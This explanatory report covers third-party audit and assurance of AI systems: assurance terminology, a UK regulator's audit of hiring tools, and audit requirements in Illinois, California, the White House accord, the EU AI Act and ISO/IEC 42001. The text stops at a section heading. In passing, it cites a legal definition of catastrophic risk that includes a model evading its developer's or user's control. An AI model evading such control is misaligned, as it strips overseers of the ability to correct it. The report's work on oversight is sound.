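# Third-party audit and assurance of AI systems, and whether audit standards can work across jurisdictions

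## What is an AI audit, and what would it mean for audits to be interoperable?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI model, a product built on it or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and ending in a reported conclusion. The term comes from accounting, where an outside accountant examines a company's books so that investors and lenders don't have to take the company's word for them. AI developers also make claims that are hard for outsiders to check, for example that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or that a chatbot will refuse to help with a cyberattack. The evidence is often confidential, and reading it takes expertise. In 2026, outside audits of such claims moved from proposal to law in some places. Audits are interoperable if an audit made for one jurisdiction is useful in another, which matters because developers sell the same systems in many countries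 at once.

The word "audit" is used loosely in this field. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a field scan that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations working on or near algorithmic audits, described such audits as poorly defined, which makes it hard to verify a claim that someone has audited a product. In September 2026, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, still used one phrase for outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems.

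Standards bodies define an audit more strictly. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish for testing and certification, defines it as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Those requirements are set before the auditor starts work. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a wider definition from a recent MIT Press book, under which an auditor may also measure a system against "expectations". A journalist who probes a hiring tool to see what turns up could count as an auditor under the wider definition but not under the stricter one. The stricter definition is more useful for interoperability, because two jurisdictions can compare their audits only if each auditor wrote down what they were auditing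 against.

### One hiring tool, five terms

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and picks people for interview. A tester feeds it applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it picks 400 of the men and 340 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.85. A test like this, which measures what the tool does, is called an evaluation. Many developers check the ratio against the "four-fifths rule", under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and this tool passes.

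An auditor treats the 0.85 as one piece of evidence in judging whether the tool meets a requirement, and also checks whether the number is reliable. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found unreliable bias tests when it audited makers of hiring tools. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that several of them had guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and then used the guesses to test for bias. The auditors judged such data too inaccurate for this purpose, so even a correctly calculated result could be worthless.

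Assurance is the justified confidence that an independent examination gives to people who rely on its conclusion. The term also covers the work that produces that confidence. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026), whose firm BABL AI sells AI audits, places assurance in a layer above testing. In that layer, an independent professional weighs the test evidence and issues an opinion that others can reasonably use. An employer considering the hiring tool wants that opinion, since few employers have staff who could interpret the raw results.

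Certification is a third party's written statement that the tool meets the requirements. When the developer issues the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certifier is competent and impartial, so it applies to the certifier and never to the tool. "Conformity assessment" is the general term for all these activities. An audit can end without a certificate, as the British ones did. A certificate is not by itself a legal guarantee.

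### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC sorts examiners by their interest in what they examine. A first-party examiner is the developer itself, or a consultant working on the developer's behalf and under its control. A second-party examiner has an interest in the tool as a user, such as an employer testing it before buying it. A third-party examiner is independent of the developer and has no such interest.

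AI researchers often define first-, second- and third-party audits differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits in the EU, classifies audits by whether the auditor has a contract with the developer. Contractors, including the big accounting firms, do second-party audits, and only organisations with no contractual tie to the developer do third-party ones. An independent accounting firm that the developer pays is therefore a third party under ISO/IEC's definition but a second party under that paper's. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) counts an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the developer, or if it has one with rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

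Even official sources differ on whether regulators' audits are second-party or third-party. ISO/IEC lists regulators that protect consumers among the bodies with a user interest, which makes their checks second-party. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general handbook for auditors, classifies regulatory audits as third-party. In the plainest sense, a third party is an examiner who is neither the developer nor its customer, which includes both regulators and paid but independent firms.

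### What an auditor can examine

An auditor of the hiring tool's model alone would check the scores it gives to a set of applications. An auditor of the deployed system also has to examine what surrounds the model. Lam and colleagues describe an interface that spreads candidates over several pages, where those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. A small gap in scores could then become a large gap in interviews, and an auditor who tested only the model would miss it.

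A third kind of audit examines the organisation's processes. It checks whether someone at the company is responsible for the risk of bias, whether that person has the power to change the product, and whether anyone has done the job in practice. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, falls into this category. As Brown points out, a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs.

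A compliance audit is a different kind of audit because it checks against a law or a policy, and the auditor may have to examine the model, the system and the organisation to do so. Auditors can also check a developer against its own promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, recommends checking each company against its stated safety policies as well as regulations and best practice. One of the British audits found that a company had told the public it kept candidate profiles for one year, but restarted that period whenever it updated a profile, and so held most of its database indefinitely. However, a company that promises little will easily pass an audit against its own promises.

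Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a conclusion about one of these objects as a conclusion about another. They argue for auditing companies as a whole, partly because a model can do harm inside a company even if the company never releases it.

### An audit step by step

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited AI hiring tools from August 2023 to May 2024. It followed the usual sequence, which begins with setting the scope, or what the audit will cover. The ICO looked at tools that find, screen and select candidates, in ten areas from data security to human review. It left out generative AI and systems that analyse biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews, so its findings don't apply to a chatbot that drafts job adverts, for example.

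An audit also needs criteria. The ICO used UK data protection law, but statutes are seldom specific enough for an auditor to use as a checklist. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the only content it prescribes, as a minimum, is an analysis of selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Lam and colleagues, most of whom worked for BABL AI, turned this into fourteen criteria. Eight concern the analysis itself, including how the developer defined a "positive outcome" and where the demographic data came from. The other six, on governance and risk assessment, are not in the law. The auditors added them because they did not think the numbers could be trusted without them. Another firm could derive different criteria from the same law.

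Auditors then gather evidence, usually from samples because their time is limited. The ICO's staff read policies and design documents and interviewed engineers and privacy officers. Auditors also need to check the evidence a developer hands over, for example by watching the developer recompute the bias figures.

The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, each of which records whether the developer meets a requirement. The conclusion is the overall result once the auditor has considered all the findings. The form of the conclusion varies a good deal in practice. Lam and colleagues insist on a pass or a fail, so that readers can act on it. The ICO sent every company an individual report and published an anonymized summary, but gave no public verdict on any tool.

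The last step is follow-up. The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. That figure needs some caution because the companies had all consented to be audited, and acceptance is only a promise to act. The ICO later checked on companies with significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had begun work on the fixes. It also described its findings as a "snapshot in time", which matters because AI products change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that audit findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions stop holding.

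### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can examine the same tool against the same criteria and still offer very different degrees of confidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), which accountants call ISAE 3000, defines two levels of assurance in terms of "engagement risk", the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information examined is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor may leave the risk higher, but the work must still increase the reader's confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. Neither definition gives a percentage.

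The wording of the auditor's conclusion shows the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the developer has stated the hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.85 correctly under the criteria. A limited assurance conclusion is worded negatively, with the auditor reporting that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. A hurried reader may confuse the two.

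Limited and reasonable assurance differ in the work required as well as the wording. For limited assurance on the 0.85 figure, an auditor would consider how the developer produced it, identify where errors are likely and focus the checks there. If something looks wrong, the auditor has to investigate until the doubt is settled. For reasonable assurance, the auditor also has to understand the developer's internal controls, such as a rule that no update ships without a new bias test. The auditor has to confirm, by more than asking staff, that the company has put the rule into practice and, if the conclusion depends on it, that the rule works.

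The IAASB also distinguishes attestation engagements, in which the developer or another party runs the tests and the auditor checks the result, from direct engagements, in which the auditor runs the tests. Lam and colleagues prefer that auditors check the developer's work because, they argue, auditors who run their own tests cannot judge them independently. They concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping.

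It is unsettled how well these terms fit AI. Brown argues that the accountants' framework should be extended rather than replaced, but concedes that it was developed for stable subject matter, while an AI system's outputs vary from run to run. Nobody has settled how many runs make a sufficient sample. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels. They say the top level, at which an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, is not yet feasible.

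### From the standard-setter to the reader

Several parties act before an employer reads a certificate for the hiring tool. A standard-setter or a legislature writes the requirements. An accreditation body assesses the auditor's competence and impartiality, the auditor examines the developer, and the developer shows the result to the people who rely on it, including employers, insurers, regulators and perhaps job applicants. One organisation can hold several of these roles. A regulator, for instance, may both commission an audit and be its main reader.

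Each link in the chain of assurance is there to address doubts about the one below it, but it can be doubted too. Lam and colleagues borrow the phrase "regress of mistrust" to describe how the public no longer has to trust the company but must trust the auditor, who then needs auditing too. The regress stops at the accreditation body, whose authority, according to ISO/IEC, can come from government, contracts or market acceptance. None of these necessarily gives the body much authority abroad, where a regulator may have no opinion of it.

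### Four levels of interoperability

Audits are interoperable to the degree that the terms, criteria, evidence or conclusions of one audit can be used in another jurisdiction. In the table, the developer has had the hiring tool audited in country A and wants to sell it in country B.

| What the two countries share | Example |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both use "third party" for any auditor independent of the developer, whoever pays. |
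| Criteria | Both require an impact ratio of at least 0.80, calculated from applicants' own statements of their sex. |
| Evidence | B accepts the records of A's test on 2,000 applications and judges them by its own rules. |
| Conclusion | B admits the tool on the strength of A's certificate, with no new examination. |

Countries can accept the same evidence even when they apply different criteria, so the levels need not be reached in order. In the earlier test on 2,000 applications, the tool selected 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women. The ratio of those rates is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. Country B might instead ask whether the gap between the sexes is too large to be chance. A gap that wide would turn up only about once in 200 tests of a tool that treated both groups alike, so the tool would fail there. The two countries could trust the same records and still reach opposite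 results, but the developer would avoid paying for a second test.

Accepting a foreign conclusion demands much more, because B then adopts A's criteria and the auditor's judgement as well as the facts. One aim of ISO's auditing principles is that auditors working independently should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. AI auditing is some way from achieving this. Brown reports that auditors examining large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act had few established criteria for judging how the algorithms behave, and each firm built its own from the text of the law. Brown expects reports to be easier to use in other jurisdictions if auditors adopt the accountants' vocabulary. That would probably make them easier to read abroad, but it wouldn't help a foreign regulator choose between two firms that agree on what "reasonable assurance" means and disagree about whether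 the hiring tool is fair.

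## Which laws and pledges call for outside audits of AI?

Very few laws require AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois passed one in 2026 for the companies that build the most capable models, and its audit requirement starts in 2028. California has decided to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an auditor by the end of 2026. The EU requires an outside assessment for some high-risk systems and lets developers assess most of the others themselves. Older laws are narrower. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of large online platforms.

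### Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to undergo third-party audits. These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that took in more than $500 million with their affiliates in the previous calendar year. The law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. California and New York regulate the same companies with nearly identical thresholds, but only require them to describe how they use third parties to assess risk.

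The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029, and its duty would begin on 1 April. Other parts of the law take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, late amendments moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Lawmakers also clarified the auditor's qualifications and the content of the audit, after concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first report, so the public may not see one until well after January 2028.

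An auditor must judge whether the developer complied with section 10 of the Act. That section requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and avoid misleading claims about risk. The required audit doesn't cover the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Latham & Watkins' alert describes the audit as covering the Act's requirements in general, which is broader than the text. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, another law firm's alert, states the scope correctly in its detailed summary but opens by describing "safety audits of frontier AI models". The audits assess compliance, and an auditor could find that a developer had complied in full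 without forming any view on whether its model is safe.

"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly here, as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias in a hiring tool.

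A developer's framework might promise to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain threshold. The auditor would check that test records exist and that someone reviewed them before release, and would report a deviation if a model was released untested. The auditor would not have to judge whether the threshold was too high, because the Act lists ten topics that a framework must address and leaves most of the content to the developer.

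The ban on misleading statements partly makes up for this. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Because the ban is also in section 10, an auditor has grounds to compare a developer's public safety claims with its internal evidence.

In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor, who doesn't need a state licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor must follow "generally accepted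 auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name any or specify whether the assurance should be limited or reasonable, so two competent firms could do very different amounts of work and both comply.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. The Act refers to materials but does not mention the model itself, so it is unclear whether an auditor could demand to run tests.

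Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The regulators have an express right only to the redacted copy. Another section exempts the full report from freedom-of-information requests, which implies that the regulators may obtain it.

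A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. The most it can pay is $1 million the first time and $3 million for every violation after that. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. A published report of a material deviation would probably hurt them more than the fine.

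The "Interoperability" section of the Illinois Act covers only federal rules and makes no similar provision for audits done for another state or a foreign regulator. A developer can comply with Illinois law by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The state may designate only those that require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. California and New York don't impose this condition, according to Morrison Foerster. A federal act on the subject exists only in draft.

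### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

California's governor approved SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both laws concern auditors, and both changed a great deal in the legislature, so descriptions of earlier drafts can be misleading.

California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the enacted text on CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has for an AI system or model and needs in order to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework, which California law requires the developer to do, would seem to need registration, but a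 laboratory that only measures how well a model writes malicious code probably would not.

An earlier draft of SB 813, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Lawmakers replaced this with wording about internal controls, which moves the audit from the system to the organisation behind it.

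To register, an auditor gives the state its contact details, its certifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", wording that allows for the possibility that there are none. It must also keep its evidence for ten years.

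AB 1405 also sets independence rules for auditors. An auditor can't evaluate a system that it designed or operated for the client, and can't assign anyone to the audit who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only during the audit, so they can join the client as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy these rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

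The audited company receives the report, and AB 1405 does not require it to publish the results. The law does not give auditors a right of access, but they must list any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to fix the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO). The chaptered text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designating an IVO. The agency has to consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies under assessment. An IVO may charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on the outcome. Each year it reports to the agency and the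 legislature on its methods and any changes to its funding, but it doesn't have to include its audit results.

The law expressly lets developers operate in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. It offers audited developers a modest benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawmakers dropped two much stronger protections that appeared in earlier drafts. One draft gave developers of certified systems a defence to liability for personal injury or property damage, and a later one presumed that they had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could prove otherwise. Either would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

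SB 813 makes some provision for reusing audits. Where practicable, the agency must align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards and avoid duplication by letting reports prepared for substantially similar requirements count. This wording isn't limited to American audits. However, the reports count only "for purposes of this section", which is about how the state designates auditors, so it is unclear whether a developer could use the clause to avoid a second audit.

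### Six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors

The federal government has relied on voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, it unveiled an accord with AI companies and an executive order. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

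The accord set no deadlines for its four commitments. Those came in December, after the signatories met the administration's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", whose creation CBS News reported in the autumn in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The six signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic; Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do. By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

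The pledges are voluntary and, as Stan points out, set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company is also to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards for safety controls are due, so the auditor may start without the criteria that an audit needs. The listed commitment is only to hire an external auditor. It doesn't specify the auditor's qualifications, what the auditor should be able to examine, or who should read the result. A company could keep the promise by hiring a frontier-safety specialist for a six-month investigation or a firm that checks whether certain documents exist.

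The pledge could still matter because it would put auditors inside these companies a year before Illinois requires any. The companies may then find it awkward to allow less access when the Illinois audits begin.

### Government testing before release is not an independent audit

President Trump signed a separate executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. It asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the process as an "independent review", and government testers are independent of the developer's management. They may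 also be able to examine dangers that few private auditors could, such as the use of classified hacking techniques.

However, this testing is an evaluation rather than an audit, because it has no stated criteria for a model to pass or fail. The June order directs agencies to develop benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities, but Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order sets no formal requirements for developers. The early testing is meant to let developers fix flaws before release.

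The government is also a customer, so it has a user's interest in the models it tests, as in a second-party check. A national security memorandum issued the same week set deadlines for buying and deploying AI across the military and the intelligence community, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The same newsletter reported that the order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which has less of a stake as a user than an intelligence agency does.

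The testing would not meet Illinois's requirements either, because the state can accept federal rules only if they require independent third-party audits. Latham & Watkins suggests that a later federal framework could qualify if it also required audits, incident reporting and risk assessment.

### The EU requires outside assessment for some high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets many developers assess their own systems, even ones it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43, a system's purpose determines whether its developer has to use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments under EU law.

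Under the AI Act, AI in a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, goes through that same check. The notified body that examines the product also examines whether its AI meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they have applied all the relevant harmonised standards. To skip it for a product containing such AI, they must also have applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission, that cover the Act's requirements.

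The Act also lists eight areas in which stand-alone systems can be high-risk. In seven of them (critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections), the developer does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration, and keeps the file in case the authorities ask for it. The hiring tool from the earlier example is in this group, so its maker could sell it throughout the EU with no outside assessment under the AI Act, while an employer in New York City would need a bias audit before using it.

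The remaining area is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition and emotion recognition. Here a developer may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. If the standards don't exist yet, or the developer has followed only part of them, it must go to a notified body. Slow progress on standards therefore leads to more outside assessment. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

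A notified body has much firmer rights of access than an Illinois auditor. It can examine the developer's training and test data, ask for further tests, and run its own if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. Its certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products and up to four for systems in the listed areas, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The authorities learn which certificates the body has issued or refused, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish the full assessment. A developer that ignores these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

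None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, moved the start date for the listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start date for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### The EU Code of Practice calls for external evaluators, with exceptions

Article 43 doesn't cover general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate and adversarially test the most capable of these models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes such risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 calls for them. Developers can sign the code as one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

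Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the external tests if, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A smaller, less capable version of an existing model might qualify. A developer can also skip them if it searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that relies on this second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

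The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is realistic, because few people can both test a model's ability to help with biological weapons and keep the results secure. But it also relaxes the duty when evaluators are scarce, and developers have some influence over that scarcity because they set the pay and working conditions. As a safeguard, a developer that uses no external evaluator must explain why to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A developer that does use one must include any available report from the evaluator in its own report to the Office.

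External evaluators under the Code do less than auditors because they are not asked for an opinion on whether the company complies with the Act. The AI Office makes that judgement. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the Act.

### Asian governments mostly encourage outside assessment

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and hiring, to try to obtain verification and certification beforehand. It also gives them a commercial incentive, because it directs public bodies to give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI. Developers of very large models have to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the government, but they don't have to hire an outsider.

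China comes closest to a general requirement, although the outside examiner is the state. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. It can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The internet regulator then reviews the filing and can test the service before its public release. A foreign regulator would find it hard to treat this as an independent audit, partly because the criteria cover political content as well as safety.

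Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not require audits or set penalties, and the government relies on voluntary guidelines for businesses. Singapore has no general AI law. It promotes AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework, and in 2025 it ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The UK's roadmap for AI assurance also aims to build a market in which companies choose to buy outside assessments.

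### The US and EU regimes compared

The table leaves out the June executive order, which provides for tests by the government, and the Asian regimes that only encourage outside assessment.

| Regime | Who is covered | Who may examine | Criteria | Access | Who sees the result | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | All materials reasonably necessary | Public and state, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2028 |
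| California AB 1405 | AI auditors; no developer has to be audited | Registered auditors | Recognised industry standards, where available | No right of access | The audited company | Removal from the registry; referral to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want IVO status | Designated IVOs | State criteria, not yet written | No right of access | State sees the IVO's methods | Loss of designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
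| White House accord deadlines | Six signatories | An "external auditor" | Not set | Not set | Not set | None; voluntary | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | AI in products that need outside checks; biometrics without full use of standards | Notified body, or a public authority for some state uses | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Data and documents; the model as a last resort | Developer; authorities learn of certificates | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2027 (biometrics); 2 August 2028 (products) |
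| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators | The Code's rules for model evaluation | Enough to carry out the tests | AI Office | Fines for breaching the Act itself | Act's duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

A large developer could fall under several of these regimes at once. OpenAI, for example, has signed both the accord and the Code, and would need a yearly audit under Illinois law if it met the revenue and computing thresholds. The firm it hires by the end of 2026 could also do the Illinois audit in 2028 if neither company has a financial interest in the other and the firm has experience employing or contracting frontier-safety experts. A developer can meet the accord's deadlines without satisfying either condition, so one that wants to keep the same auditor would do well to check both before signing the contract.

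## What do the main audit standards check?

Most AI audit standards check how a company manages its AI, and few test how the AI behaves. ISO/IEC 42001, the best known, sets out the processes a company needs to handle AI risk. EN 18286 sets out the processes that developers of high-risk systems need to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The US government's NIST framework is voluntary guidance with no pass mark, and SOC 2, a type of accountants' report, is mainly about security. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (programs that take actions such as issuing refunds), is the only one of the five that requires regular outside tests of what a system does.

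### ISO/IEC 42001 covers the company's processes

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run its AI work. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of AI governance frameworks, it has the same layout as ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). A company already certified to either standard can therefore reuse much of its paperwork.

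The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The last column of the table gives an example of what an auditor might ask the maker of the hiring tool to show.

| Clause | What the company must do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers | A scope statement that includes the hiring tool |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The name of the manager who answers for bias |
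| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, set objectives | A risk assessment that considers unfair rejections |
| 7. Support | Provide staff, skills and documentation | Training records for the people who test the tool |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments when needed | A fresh risk assessment after a major update |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, hold management reviews | The latest internal audit report |
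| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Records of how the company handled a complaint |

Clause 6 shapes the rest of the management system more than any other clause. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains that the company identifies what could go wrong, how serious and how likely it is, and which risks need action. The company then chooses controls, or specific safeguards, such as a rule for checking training data. It compares its choices with the list in the standard's Annex A, adds any it missed, and gets management to approve the plan. A separate assessment considers how the AI system could affect individuals and society, including through misuse.

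Annex A has 38 controls, by The Art of Service's count, covering areas such as data quality, testing, suppliers and information for users. A company doesn't have to adopt them all. It lists the controls it considers necessary in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding each one. The maker of the hiring tool might exclude some controls on model development because it buys its model from another firm. The auditor can challenge a weak reason, but two certified companies can still have quite different controls, so a customer would learn more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate.

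The controls also leave the company to set its own targets. One control requires the company to define how it will test an AI system and what criteria it will use, but the control gives no figures. The hiring tool's maker could decide that an impact ratio of 0.80 is acceptable, or 0.70. An auditor might question the lower figure if the company's policy promised equal treatment, but could not cite a minimum ratio in the standard.

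### How a company gets and keeps an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Private certifiers, rather than ISO itself, carry out the audits under rules that include a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the two stages of an audit. In Stage 1, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the management system is well designed. In Stage 2, the auditor looks for evidence that people follow it, for example by interviewing staff and checking that a few recent updates went through the required tests.

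The auditor records each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system works at all, as when a company has never done the risk assessment that its own procedure demands. A minor one might be a single missing signature. According to Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a certifier's guide, the company has to fix major nonconformities before it gets the certificate. The certifier can usually accept a plan for fixing minor ones.

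The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year in between and a full audit to renew it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveillance audits concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. A developer may replace the model behind its product several times between visits. At the next visit, the auditor would check whether the developer followed its update procedure, and would probably look closely at only some of the updates.

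### A certificate does not describe any model's behaviour

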